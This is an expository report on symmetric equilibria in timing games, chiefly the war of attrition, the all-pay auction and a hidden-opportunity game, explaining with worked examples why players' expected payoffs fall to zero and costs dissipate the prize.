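# Symmetric equilibria of n-player timing games with costs, and why expected payoffs fall to zero

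## Random timing, costs and what a zero payoff means

In a timing game, each player chooses a time, or a set of times, at which to act or quit. For example, two firms may each decide how long to stay in a market too small for both, or traders may try to get their orders to an exchange just after a price moves. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, the biologist John Maynard Smith (1974) analysed animal displays, which are contests without physical contact won by whichever animal continues longer. Waiting or acting usually costs something in these games. When the players are identical, the standard solution of many such games is for each player to choose a time at random, and each player's expected payoff is exactly zero.

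This doesn't mean that nobody wins. Some players come out ahead and others behind, and zero is the average, measured against the alternative of staying out. (The theory assumes that players care only about this average, not about risk.)

### A dollar between two players

*Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) discusses a simple game that illustrates all the terms. A dollar lies between two players, and either may grab it at each of a series of fixed dates. A player who grabs alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both grab at the same date, each loses 1. If neither does, the dollar stays there until the next date.

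A pure strategy is a plan that involves no chance, such as "grab at date 3 if the dollar is still there" or "never grab". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which the player draws the time to grab. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin at each date and grabs on the first heads uses a mixed strategy with probability 1/2 on date 1, 1/4 on date 2, 1/8 on date 3 and so on. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of times it may produce, and an atom is a single time with positive probability. In the coin example, every date is in the support and is also an atom. When time is continuous, the support need not contain any atoms. If a player picks a moment uniformly at random from an hour, the support is the whole hour, but there are no atoms because each exact instant has probability zero.

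A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponents' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The definition goes back to *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). The dollar game has several Nash equilibria. In one, Ann grabs at every date and Bob never does. Ann gets 1, the highest possible payoff, and Bob gets 0, which is better than losing 1, as he would if he grabbed when she does. In another, both toss the fair coin. This is the only symmetric equilibrium, meaning that both players use the same strategy, drawing independently from the same distribution.

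The zero-payoff result applies only to symmetric equilibria. In the example of Ann's dollar, the asymmetric equilibrium wastes nothing, but it requires Ann and Bob to have settled beforehand who gives way. It's hard to see how two strangers with nothing to tell them apart would manage that.

### Every time in use pays the same

Ann is willing to randomize only if Bob's coin is fair. Suppose Bob grabs with probability q at every date. Ann's expected payoff from grabbing at date 1 is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. If she plans to grab at date 2, she faces the same gamble only if Bob didn't grab at date 1, so her expected payoff is (1 − q)(1 − 2q). For date 3 it is (1 − q)²(1 − 2q), and so on. If q is below 1/2, date 1 is better than every later date, so Ann has no reason to randomize. If q is above 1/2, every date has a negative expected payoff, so she does better never to grab. If q is exactly 1/2,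 every date gives her an expected payoff of zero, so she is willing to randomize.

The general rule behind this is the indifference principle: every time in the support of an equilibrium strategy must give the same expected payoff, and no time outside it may give more. This is because the payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the times in it, so if one of those times gave a lower payoff than the rest, the player could drop it and raise the average. Nash gave a version of this as a test for equilibrium, in which players use only pure strategies that are optimal for them. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter by Osborne (2004), adds the corollary that analyses of timing games use most: a player's equilibrium payoff equals her payoff from any single action that she uses with positive probability.

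In continuous time, a single instant usually has probability zero, so Osborne restates the condition to require that no time yields more than the equilibrium payoff and that the times yielding less have, taken together, probability zero. The support can therefore include an instant that yields less. If the payoff changes continuously with the chosen time, however, the support cannot include such an instant, because the instants close to it would also yield less, and together they would have positive probability.

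The equilibrium payoff can therefore be found by calculating the payoff of whichever strategy in the support is easiest to work out. If that payoff is zero, the player expects zero from the whole game. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) apply this to the war of attrition, in which players incur a cost to stay in and the last one left takes the prize. The equilibrium strategy must earn the same as quitting at once, which is zero.

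A player who can stay out for free will never accept an expected loss, so the equilibrium payoff is at least zero. This doesn't rule out a positive payoff. To show that the payoff is zero, we need to explain for each game why some strategy that the players actually use earns exactly zero.

A standard objection to random timing is that players have no reason to draw times with exactly the right probabilities if every time in the support gives the same expected payoff. Osborne grants that they have no positive incentive to do so, but he interprets the equilibrium as a steady state in which nobody has a reason to change their behaviour. On this reading, the same pattern may also come from a population in which different people each stick to a different fixed time. John Harsanyi offered another answer in 1973. If each player's costs vary slightly in ways the others can't see, each may choose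 a definite time and still look random from outside.

### Why identical players can't settle on a time

Suppose two players in a war of attrition compete for a $10 prize, waiting costs each of them $1 a minute, and they split the prize if they tie. If both plan to quit at minute 3, each nets $2. But a player who waits one more second wins the whole $10 and nets almost $7. At any other shared quitting time, waiting a second longer also wins the whole prize instead of half at almost no extra cost, so no shared fixed time can be an equilibrium.

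In other games, players worry about being pre-empted. Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Timing Games*, study what this report calls the hidden-opportunity game, in which a prize appears at an unseen random time and goes to the first player to act after it. An attempt at the very end of the period wins the prize whenever it appeared, unless a rival has acted in between. Each player therefore wants to act late, but slightly earlier than any rival. If two players plan to act at the same instant, either can move slightly earlier, give up almost nothing and avoid sharing the prize. Mazorra and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, symmetric or otherwise. The war of attrition does have asymmetric pure equilibria, much like Ann's, so players there have to randomise only because they are required to use the same strategy.

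Randomizing isn't enough if an atom remains. If the rival for the $10 prize quits at exactly minute 3 with probability 0.2, a player who planned to quit then can gain by staying one second longer. One time in five, this turns a tie worth $5 into a win worth $10, an average gain of $1, and the extra second costs less than two cents. With a millisecond instead of a second, the cost is almost zero and the average gain is still $1. So quitting at minute 3 can't be a best reply, and since both players use the same strategy, neither would put an atom there. In the hidden-opportunity game, players gain by acting slightly earlier instead, and Mazorra and colleagues use this to rule out atoms at every time in the period. Payoffs then change continuously with the times of the attempts, which removes the stray exceptions to the indifference principle.

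The argument against atoms does not apply to "never act", which can carry positive probability because players who stay out have nothing to tie over. It also assumes that players can shift their timing slightly. In the dollar game they can grab only at fixed dates, so the equilibrium survives even though every date is an atom.

Laraki and colleagues point out that the dollar game has no symmetric equilibrium in continuous time, not even an approximate one. If Bob's grabbing time has no atoms, Ann can grab at the very start and collect the dollar with no risk of a collision, so she won't randomise over later times. If Bob's strategy has an atom at the start, she risks a collision there and does better by grabbing an instant later. Nash proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, but a game with a continuum of times isn't finite, so anyone who claims a symmetric equilibrium in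 continuous time has to construct it or prove separately that it exists.

### Three kinds of cost

Three games recur below, and they differ in what the players incur costs for. Suppose Ann chooses 6 and Bob chooses 2. In the war of attrition and the hidden-opportunity game, these numbers are minutes on a ten-minute clock. In the all-pay auction, where the highest bidder wins but everyone pays, they are bids in dollars.

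| Game | Rule for costs | Ann pays | Bob pays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War of attrition | $1 for each minute still in | $2 | $2 | Ann |
| All-pay auction | own bid, win or lose | $6 | $2 | Ann |
| Hidden-opportunity game | $1 for each attempt | $1 | $1 | Bob if the prize appears before minute 2, Ann if between minutes 2 and 6, otherwise nobody |

In the war of attrition, Ann was ready to pay $6, but what she actually paid depended on when Bob left, because that ended the contest. In the all-pay auction, she pays her full bid, however low Bob's is. A bid plays the same part as a time, since both are points on a line and the higher point wins, so the two games differ only in what the players pay.

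Waiting is free in the hidden-opportunity game. An attempt costs the same at minute 6 as at minute 1, and the only drawback of waiting is that a rival may get there first. So the cost of waiting can't explain zero payoffs in this game. Players may also buy several attempts, paying for each. Mazorra and colleagues contrast this game with the war of attrition, where players choose when to exit rather than when to enter and how often.

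### The chance that no opponent acts

A player who makes an attempt at time z wins a prize that appeared at time t if no opponent acts between t and z. The probability that no opponent acts in that interval is called the void probability, V(t,z). Ties have probability zero when the timing has no atoms.

For two independent opponents it is a product. Suppose that each acts exactly once, and let F(x) be the probability that an opponent has acted by time x. One opponent acts between t and z with probability F(z) − F(t), and so leaves the interval empty with probability 1 − F(z) + F(t). Both leave it empty with probability

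V(t,z) = (1 − F(z) + F(t))².

If each of two opponents picks a time uniformly between 0 and 1, then V(0.5, 0.8) = 0.7² = 0.49, so an attempt at 0.8 has roughly an even chance of catching a prize that appeared at 0.5. With n players, the exponent is the number of opponents, n − 1.

When opponents act more than once, the spacing of their attempts matters, even if the average number of attempts stays the same. If an opponent makes two attempts at independent uniform times, both miss a given half of the period with probability 1/4. If the opponent instead draws one time at random from the first half and always tries again exactly half a period later, every interval half a period long contains an attempt, so the void probability over it is zero.

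### Where the value goes

A player's expected payoff is the expected value of what that player wins, minus the expected cost. Add this up over all the players. If every payoff is zero, the sum is zero, and so

total expected cost = total expected value won.

When the players' expected payoffs add up to zero, their costs use up, on average, everything they win. This is called full dissipation. If players can stay out for free, nobody's expected payoff is below zero, so a total of zero means that each player's expected payoff is exactly zero.

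When somebody first grabs in the dollar game, three outcomes are equally likely: Ann grabs alone, Bob grabs alone, or both grab. Together, the players win one dollar with probability 2/3 and lose two dollars with probability 1/3, so their combined expected payoff is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

The winnings total 2/3 rather than 1 because nobody gets the dollar when players collide. Winnings can also fall short of the prize in the hidden-opportunity game, where the prize may appear after everyone's last attempt. Costs equal the value players capture, which can be less than the prize on offer. Mazorra and colleagues bound this shortfall by showing that, with a prize of 1 and an attempt cost of c, the expected total number of attempts in equilibrium lies between 1/c − 1 and 1/c. At c = 0.1, players make between nine and ten attempts on average, although a single attempt at the end of the period would have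 caught the prize.

The value that players dissipate is sometimes transferred to someone else rather than destroyed. When an attempt is a blockchain transaction, the fee may go to the operator that puts the transactions in order. But when two animals spend an hour displaying at each other, nobody gains the time they lose.

Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that a firm that pays to win or protect a monopoly uses up part of the profit, and Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that invests $99 to secure a profit of $100. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, assumed that firms compete for a monopoly until the expected profit from obtaining it is zero, so that their total spending equals its expected value. In a timing game, a zero expected payoff must instead follow from the players' best replies, and it may not when the players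 are unequal. Rogerson (1979), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, found that firms with an advantage, such as an incumbent defending a franchise that regulators periodically reassign, keep part of the monopoly profit.

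## The war of attrition, from two players to n

In the simplest war of attrition, two players compete for a prize worth v, and each loses k per unit of time until one quits and the other takes the prize. Maynard Smith chose units of time that make k equal to 1 and looked for a rule for choosing when to quit that could last in an animal population.

### Two players and the rate k/v

Suppose Ann and Bob are both still in, and Ann considers staying for one more short stretch of time, dt. The stretch costs her k dt. If Bob quits at rate r per unit of time, he quits during the stretch with probability r dt, and Ann then wins v. Her net gain from staying is therefore (rv − k) dt. If r is above k/v, she prefers to stay, and if r is below k/v, she prefers to quit now. She is willing to randomise only if

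r = k/v.

The same condition applies at every moment, so Bob's quitting rate is constant and his quitting time is exponentially distributed. He is still in at time t with probability exp(−kt/v), and his mean quitting time is v/k. In the symmetric equilibrium, Ann draws her quitting time from the same distribution.

Quitting at once is in the support, and it earns zero. Ann incurs no cost, and because Bob's distribution has no atom at time zero, she has no chance of winning. By the indifference principle, every other quitting time must earn zero too, and a direct calculation confirms this. If Ann plans to quit at time t, she wins with probability 1 − exp(−kt/v), so her expected winnings are v(1 − exp(−kt/v)). The contest lasts (v/k)(1 − exp(−kt/v)) on average. Each unit of time costs her k, so her expected cost is also v(1 − exp(−kt/v)).

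With v = $10 and k = $1 a minute, each player's quitting time averages 10 minutes, which is a quitting rate of 0.1 per minute. The contest ends when the first player quits. This happens at a combined rate of 0.2 per minute, so the expected length is 5 minutes. Both players pay for those 5 minutes, so the total expected cost is $10, the full value of the prize. Doubling k would halve the expected length and leave the total expected cost at $10.

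Individual contests vary widely around this average. About 14% of them last longer than 10 minutes, so even the winner pays more than the prize is worth. Staying in that long isn't irrational, because the money already spent is gone whatever Ann does next, and another minute still costs her $1 and gives her roughly one chance in ten of winning $10.

A constant quitting rate also means that the time already spent doesn't help predict how much longer a rival will last. Maynard Smith predicted that animals would vary greatly in how long they persist. He also predicted that they would display with the same intensity however soon they were going to give up, since an animal that revealed its intentions would help its opponent. He found that both predictions agreed fairly well with a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied greatly in length and the eventual loser behaved much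 like the eventual winner until near the end. He admitted that the model didn't explain why the fish used so many different displays.

Maynard Smith argued that v measures the difference between winning and losing, so a payoff of zero does not imply that animals starve by spending on fighting all the energy they get from food. If the loser can find a similar item of food elsewhere, v is only the energy it takes to find it. For two birds contesting a territory, v is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place.

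### Stability in a population

Maynard Smith asked for more than a Nash equilibrium. He wanted an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that resists invasion by a rare alternative once the whole population uses it. Every fixed quitting time earns zero against the exponential strategy, so a mutant with a fixed time does no worse against the population than the population does against itself. What matters then is how the two strategies do against the mutant. With k = 1 and a mutant that always quits at time m, the exponential strategy does better by

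2v exp(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m.

For v = 10, this advantage is smallest, at about $1.93, when m is about 6.9 minutes. The mutants do badly because both pay for the full time m when two of them meet.

Bishop and Cannings proved in 1978 that the exponential strategy with mean v is the only evolutionarily stable one in this game, as Helgesson and Wennberg recount in *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012). Bishop and Cannings also let rewards and costs change over time in more general ways and let contests have a maximum length. They found that such a symmetric two-player game has at most one evolutionarily stable strategy, according to Wang's *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information* (2022).

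A stable outcome isn't necessarily good for the group. Maynard Smith noted that the group would do best if contests lasted only a very short random time.

### If one player is sure to stay

As in the dollar game, the zero payoff depends on symmetry. If Ann will never quit, Bob's best reply is to quit at once, and Ann gets the $10 for free.

Ann's plan need not be an empty threat. If Bob is unexpectedly still there at minute 1, Ann expects him to quit in the next instant, so staying is still her best reply. A threat with an end date is weaker. If Ann plans to quit at minute 12, Bob does best to quit at the start, because outlasting her would cost him $12. But if he were still in at minute 11, he would pay one more dollar and take the prize. An equilibrium is called subgame perfect if the players' plans remain best replies from every point that the game could reach. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson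 (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, showed that if at least one player would rather concede at the start than have both hold out to the end, the game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which one player concedes immediately. In their view, this condition holds in every interesting application.

Animals can reach a similar outcome without agreement if they can see a difference between them, even one that doesn't affect who would win a long contest. Maynard Smith considered a rule under which the first animal to arrive is prepared to stay for longer than the prize is worth and the second leaves at once. If each animal is equally likely to arrive first, it expects v/2 per contest, or $5 in the example, instead of zero. The opposite rule, in which the first arrival leaves, is just as stable, but a population can't use both.

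Once such a difference is visible, the exponential strategy is still a Nash equilibrium but is no longer evolutionarily stable. A few animals that follow the arrival rule earn zero against the exponential majority, just as the majority does against itself. But when they meet one another they average $5, while an exponential player who meets one of them averages less than $3.68. The arrival rule therefore spreads. Maynard Smith cited an experiment on hamadryas baboons in which a male spent 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. Once let in, the second male avoided a fight and left the female with the first. When the males' roles were reversed with a different female, the first arrival again kept her.

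The case for the symmetric equilibrium is therefore strongest when the players have no differences to guide them. Steg (2018) points out in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* that, in timing games more generally, pure-strategy equilibria typically give the players unequal payoffs that depend only on their roles.

### The full set of two-player equilibria

There is a continuum of equilibria between the symmetric one and immediate surrender. Suppose Bob quits at once with probability q and otherwise draws his time from the usual exponential distribution, while Ann always uses the exponential distribution. After the first instant, each faces the same rival as in the symmetric equilibrium, so both are still willing to randomise. Bob's expected payoff is zero, and Ann's is qv because she wins at no cost with probability q. If q is 0.3 in the $10 contest, Ann expects $3, Bob expects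 nothing, and they spend $7 between them on average. As q rises from 0 to 1, the expected total cost falls from the whole prize to nothing.

Hendricks and colleagues worked out all the Nash equilibria for general payoffs, including unequal ones. They found that when both players quit gradually, at most one of them can have an atom at time zero, and neither can have one later, except at a final deadline. They can't both have an atom at time zero because either would gain by waiting an instant. A later atom is impossible even if only one player has it. If Bob alone quit at exactly minute 3 with positive probability, Ann would never quit just before then, since she would rather wait for him. Bob would then gain nothing by staying through those last moments and would do better to leave a little earlier.

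With a deadline, gradual quitting ends before the contest does. Suppose the $10 contest stops at minute 8, and two players who are both still in split the prize. From minute 3, staying to the end costs $5 and brings $5 if the rival also stays. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players therefore quit at the usual rate until minute 3, and if both are still in then, they stay to the end. Quitting at once is still in the support of each player's strategy, so the expected payoff is still zero.

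If Bob's cost is instead $1.25 a minute, staying to the end is worth the cost to him only from minute 4, so the two players no longer have a common moment at which to stop quitting. Hendricks and colleagues showed that without one, a game of this kind has no equilibrium with gradual quitting, and one player concedes at the start. They concluded that economists should expect gradual quitting in a contest with a deadline only if they have a special reason to think the players are identical.

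### Unequal players and random markets

Without a deadline, unequal players can both quit at random times and have expected payoffs of zero. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, gives an example in which waiting costs each player $1 per minute and the prize is worth $5 to player 1 and $10 to player 2. Each player's quitting rate depends on the rival's value, because it must keep the rival indifferent between waiting and quitting. Player 1 quits at a rate of 1/10 per minute and player 2 at 1/5, so the player who values the prize less wins two times out of three. The contest lasts 3⅓ minutes on average and costs the players a combined $6.67, equal to the expected value of the prize to its winner.

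Levin calls this outcome odd and suggests that it may be more realistic for player 1 to drop out immediately. A small change to the game supports this suggestion. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being a stubborn type who never quits. By Levin's solution, the game then has a unique equilibrium, in which player 1 quits at once with probability 0.9. Player 2's expected payoff rises from zero to about $9, and approaches $10 as the chance of stubbornness shrinks. If both players value the prize equally and are equally likely to be stubborn, neither quits at time zero with positive probability. An ordinary player's expected payoff remains zero, so the argument supports the zero payoff for identical players. Private information about values does not by itself remove the asymmetric equilibria, as Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and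 Winter (2026) use a small chance of stubbornness to select the symmetric equilibrium in that setting too.

Random changes in the cost of fighting may also eliminate gradual attrition. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, studied two players whose payoffs vary randomly while they fight and who would receive different amounts on leaving. The players could be firms in a declining market whose assets would sell for different sums. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each player's plan depends only on current conditions and is a best reply at every point. They concluded that all such equilibria in this game are in pure strategies, so the players do not wear each other down gradually.

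The reason is similar to the one in the deadline example. A firm that leaves at a steady random rate over a range of market conditions is losing money there, and only the chance that its rival will leave makes up for the loss. So both firms must randomise over the same range. That range must begin at the point where a firm would leave if it had no hope of outlasting its rival. Firms with different exit payoffs would leave at different points, so they have no common range.

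Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, replied that this conclusion is unwarranted, because a firm can also randomise at a single level of market conditions. In their equilibrium, the firm with less to gain from selling its assets sometimes leaves when conditions reach the level at which it would quit against a rival who never leaves. The other firm leaves for certain if conditions fall to a lower level, which is just high enough to make the first firm indifferent between staying and leaving. Unequal firms can therefore fight a war of attrition in a random market, but at least one of them expects to gain from it. At the level where the first firm randomises, its market value falls to what its assets would fetch, while its rival's value reaches a peak. Identical firms also have an equilibrium in which each is worth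 exactly its liquidation value throughout the range in which they fight, the counterpart of a zero payoff.

### Many players who commit to unseen times

With more than two players, the outcome depends on whether they can watch each other leave. In *The n-Person War of Attrition*, Haigh and Cannings (1989) analysed several versions. In the simplest, n players compete for one prize, and each chooses a quitting time in advance and cannot change it when others drop out. Such commitments can be realistic in business. In *A Reverse War of Attrition*, which is about a game where waiting earns money, Stańczak and Struski (2026) mention factories that book maintenance shutdowns and crews ahead of time.

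Ann now wins only if she outlasts every rival, so all that matters to her is the latest of their quitting times. Let H(t) be the probability that no rival stays beyond t. If the contest is still on at time t, staying for a further dt costs Ann k dt. Viewed from the start, the contest is still on with probability 1 − H(t), and the last rival leaves during that stretch with probability H′(t) dt. Ann is indifferent between quitting times if

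v H′(t) = k(1 − H(t)).

With no atom at time zero, H(0) = 0, and the solution is

H(t) = 1 − exp(−kt/v).

The rivals as a group are therefore equivalent to the single opponent in the two-player game. Since each of the n − 1 rivals draws a time independently from the same distribution F, the probability that all have left by t is F(t) to the power n − 1. Each player's own distribution is therefore

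F(t) = (1 − exp(−kt/v))^(1/(n−1)).

*The n-Person War of Attrition* proves, for k = 1, that this is the only evolutionarily stable strategy of the game.

With three players, F is the square root of H. In the $10 contest, the average planned quitting time falls from 10 minutes to about 6.1, and half of all planned times are under 2.9 minutes. The probability that a player plans to quit within the first six seconds rises from 1% in the two-player game to about 10%. F still has no atom at zero, so quitting at once, which is in the support, earns nothing.

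The players still use up the whole prize on average. Ann pays at rate k while she and at least one rival are still in, so her expected cost is the integral of k(1 − F)(1 − H) over time. The indifference condition lets us replace k(1 − H) dt with v dH. The cost then becomes the integral of v(1 − √H) as H runs from 0 to 1, which is v(1 − 2/3), or v/3. Three players together therefore pay v. The same calculation for n players gives v/n each.

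In the $10 example, the first player leaves after about 1.2 minutes on average and the second after about 4.4. The winner stops paying when the second leaves, so the three pay about $1.2, $4.4 and $4.4, which add up to $10.

### Why three players can't leave gradually in full view

The three-player solution works only because the players can't see who has quit. Suppose Ann is still in after 2.9 minutes and the contest isn't over. There is a two-thirds chance that only one rival is left, and that rival is quitting at a rate of 0.15 per minute. There is a one-third chance that both rivals are still in, and then Ann has practically no chance of winning in the next instant, because both would have to quit. Her average chance of winning is therefore 0.1 per minute, which equals k/v and makes her indifferent between staying and quitting. If she could see how many rivals were left, she would stay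 when there was one and quit when there were two.

Now suppose the players can see each other leave and revise their plans. Once one of the three players leaves, the remaining two fight the symmetric two-player contest, which is worth zero to each of them. A player who outlasts the first leaver therefore gains only entry to a contest worth zero, after paying k per minute to get there. Nobody would pay for that, so three players can't all leave gradually.

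The players also can't all leave immediately with the same positive probability. If they did, a player who stayed would sometimes find both rivals gone and take the $10 for free. Staying would then be better than leaving, so nobody would want to leave. The game with visible exits therefore has no symmetric equilibrium in continuous time.

Gradual exit becomes possible if second place is worth something. Haigh and Cannings also studied a game in which each place has its own prize and the remaining players start afresh after every exit. Helgesson and Wennberg give the solution for a waiting cost of 1. In round j of a game with N players, each remaining player draws an exponential waiting time with mean (N − j)(Vⱼ₊₁ − Vⱼ), where Vⱼ is the prize for the player who leaves in that round. The mean depends on the gap between prizes because outlasting one more rival raises a player's guaranteed prize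 by that amount.

The table applies this to three players when the top prize is $10 and the first to leave gets nothing.

| Second prize | Average time to first exit | Average further time to second exit | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2 min 40 s | 3 min | $14 |
| $1 | 40 s | 4 min 30 s | $11 |
| $0.10 | 4 s | 4 min 57 s | $10.10 |

In every row, the players spend the full value of both prizes, and each has an expected payoff of zero. As the second prize shrinks, the first exit comes sooner, until one of the three players has to leave immediately. If the player in last place also received a prize, each player's expected payoff would equal that prize, and the players would waste only the amount by which the other prizes exceed it.

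If players must instead commit to their times in advance, a game with several prizes may have no evolutionarily stable strategy. Helgesson and Wennberg proved that the difference between the two versions disappears as the number of players goes to infinity, if the prizes rise smoothly from place to place. In this limit, a player who waits longer gets a better prize, but the extra waiting cost exactly offsets the gain, so every player's net payoff equals the lowest prize.

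### Who leaves first

With a single prize and visible exits, equilibria exist if the players use different strategies. Suppose everyone expects Carol to leave at once and Ann and Bob to fight on. All three still expect zero, and the total cost is still $10. Carol has no reason to stay, because she would wait 5 minutes on average for Ann or Bob to quit, at a cost of $5, and then enter a two-player contest worth zero. Wang proved a general version of this result for players with known values. If the game ends after K exits, K − 1 players can leave immediately while the rest fight over the last exit. When the players are about equally strong, any K − 1 of them can be the ones who leave.

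The players can also agree in advance on what happens after the first exit. Levin describes a five-player example, and the idea also works with three. Suppose that if Ann leaves first, Carol quits at once and Bob wins; if Bob leaves first, Carol wins; and if Carol leaves first, Ann wins. The first exit now determines the winner, and each player wins if one particular rival leaves first. Each player therefore leaves at rate k/v. In the $10 contest, the first exit comes after 3⅓ minutes on average, when the three players have together paid $10. Gradual exit is possible here because the contest that follows the first exit is no longer worth zero to everyone, but the players need a shared convention that treats them differently.

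A contest that needs only one exit avoids this difficulty. Suppose three identical players compete for two prizes of $10. A player who stays wins a prize if either rival leaves, so each player needs to quit at only half the usual rate, or 0.05 per minute. The first exit takes 6⅔ minutes on average, and the three players together spend an average of $20, which equals the total value of the prizes. Wang shows that players with different known values and costs can also have an equilibrium of this kind, with an expected payoff of zero for everyone. In his example, three firms compete in a market with room for two, and the most efficient firm leaves with probability 0.52 and the least efficient with probability 0.14. The equilibrium exists only if the weakest player isn't too weak, whereas two unequal players always have one. Kambe (2019) points out in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility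 of a noncompromising type* that the set of players who are actively fighting can change over time only when there are more than two players.

### N prizes and N + K firms

Bulow and Klemperer (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, studied N + K firms that compete for N prizes, so K firms have to give up. The firms have private values, meaning each knows what a prize is worth to itself but not to the others. Firms that look identical therefore leave at different times, because those with lower values give up sooner. The zero-payoff result also doesn't carry over, since firms with high values have a positive expected payoff.

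If leaving stops a firm's costs, as when firms abandon a market that is too small for all of them, the K − 1 firms with the lowest values leave instantly. The remaining N + 1 firms, one more than there are prizes, fight until one gives up. Wang relays the intuition. Suppose a firm is about to leave, and K others must leave before it can win. Waiting a short time ε costs an amount proportional to ε, but the chance that K rivals all leave in that time is proportional to ε^K. For example, if each rival leaves in the next few seconds with probability 1%, two independent rivals both leave with probability 0.01%. When K is greater than 1, the chance is too small to justify even a very short wait.

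The result is different if firms continue to pay after giving up. In Bulow and Klemperer's example, an industry is choosing a technical standard, and every firm loses money until the industry settles on one, including firms that have stopped pushing their own. Each firm's exit time then depends neither on K nor on what the other firms do. Levin explains why with a faculty meeting that nobody may leave until five people have volunteered for a committee. When several more volunteers are still needed, a person about to volunteer has no immediate chance of escaping the committee. Volunteers also have to stay in the meeting, so the person's timing matters to them only if volunteering sooner would shorten it. If it would, everyone in that position would volunteer sooner. In equilibrium, therefore, volunteering sooner can't shorten the meeting, and this holds if nobody's timing responds to the number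 of volunteers so far.

Levin also covers the cases in between, where players who have given up pay a fraction c of the full cost. With two surplus players, exits come 1/c times as fast as they would if players used the same timing as when one surplus player remains. Each further surplus player multiplies the speed by another 1/c. If volunteers can do other work during the meeting and c is one tenth, the stage with two surplus players runs at ten times the pace of the final stage, and the stage with three at a hundred times. As c approaches zero, all the exits before the last take almost no time. Taking this limit avoids the problem that no symmetric equilibrium exists when c is exactly zero, which Levin also notes for private values.

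## The all-pay auction

In a first-price all-pay auction, n bidders submit sealed bids for a prize worth v. The highest bidder wins, and everyone pays their own bid. The auction has complete information if every bidder knows what the prize is worth to all the others. Economists use all-pay auctions to model lobbying, research races and competition for promotion, where the losers can't get back the money or effort they put in.

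Baye, Kovenock and de Vries describe the war of attrition as a second-price all-pay auction in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996), because the winner pays only until the last rival quits. In the first-price all-pay auction, the winner pays the full bid. Bidding more than v therefore never makes sense, whereas the costs in a war of attrition can exceed the prize, as Hillman and Samet point out in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (1987).

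### The symmetric equilibrium

Hillman and Samet show that the auction has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Anyone who makes a positive bid that is sure to lose would do better to bid nothing, so all the positive bids would have to be equal. If several bidders tied, any of them could add a cent and win outright. If only one person made a positive bid, that person could bid less and still win. And if nobody bid anything, anyone could win the prize by bidding a cent. The auction therefore has no counterpart to the war-of-attrition equilibrium in which Ann is sure to stay and Bob gives up at once. If Bob bid nothing, Ann would cut her bid to almost nothing, and Bob would then outbid her.

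Suppose instead that all n bidders draw their bids from the same distribution F. F has no atoms, because anyone who might tie could gain by bidding slightly more. Its support must start at zero. If the lowest bid in the support were $1, a bidder who chose it would almost certainly lose and waste the dollar. A bidder who bids zero pays nothing and wins nothing, so by the indifference principle every bid in the support must have an expected payoff of zero.

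Let H(x) be the probability that no rival bids more than x. A bid of x then has an expected payoff of vH(x) − x, and setting this to zero gives

H(x) = x/v.

As with unseen quitting times in the war of attrition, H(x) is F(x) to the power n − 1, so

F(x) = (x/v)^(1/(n−1)) for bids between 0 and v.

The bids have to go all the way up to v. If players never bid more than $9 for a $10 prize, anyone who bid $9 would be certain to win and would make a $1 profit.

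The highest rival bid is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and v. Raising a bid by a dollar always costs a dollar, so every extra dollar must raise the chance of winning by the same amount, 1/v. In the war of attrition with unseen exits, the last rival's quitting time is instead exponentially distributed, because a player who plans to stay another minute incurs the cost of that minute only if a rival is still there then. Later minutes are less likely to be needed, so they can add less to the chance of winning.

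The expected bid is the integral of the probability that a bid exceeds x:

∫₀^v [1 − (x/v)^(1/(n−1))] dx = v − v(n − 1)/n = v/n.

The n bidders therefore spend a total of v on average, the full value of the prize. This total follows more quickly from the zero expected payoff. Each player wins with probability 1/n, so each player's expected winnings are v/n, and their expected bid must also be v/n.

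The payoff is exactly zero only if bidders can raise their bids by arbitrarily small amounts. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (1994), Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found symmetric equilibria with expected payoffs anywhere between zero and $1 for two players who bid in whole dollars for a $10 prize. If the players bid in cents, each player's expected payoff is at most one cent.

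### How bids change with the number of players

With two bidders and a $10 prize, each bid is uniformly distributed between zero and $10, with an average of $5. The winner pays $6.67 on average and the loser $3.33. The two bids add up to more than $10 in half of all auctions.

With five bidders, F(x) is the fourth root of x/10. The average bid falls to $2, but half of all bids are below 63 cents and almost a third are below 10 cents. About one bid in six is above $5, and these large bids make up much of the average. The winner pays $5.56 on average, and the four losers pay $1.11 each.

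| Bidders | Median bid | Bids below 10 cents | Average bid | Average winning bid | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.00 | 1% | $5.00 | $6.67 | $10 |
| 5 | $0.63 | 32% | $2.00 | $5.56 | $10 |
| 20 | less than a cent | 78% | $0.50 | $5.13 | $10 |

With 20 bidders, most bid almost nothing. Each still faces the same competition as a bidder with one rival, because the highest of the 19 other bids is uniformly distributed between zero and $10. As the number of bidders grows, the average winning bid approaches $5, and so does the average total of the losing bids.

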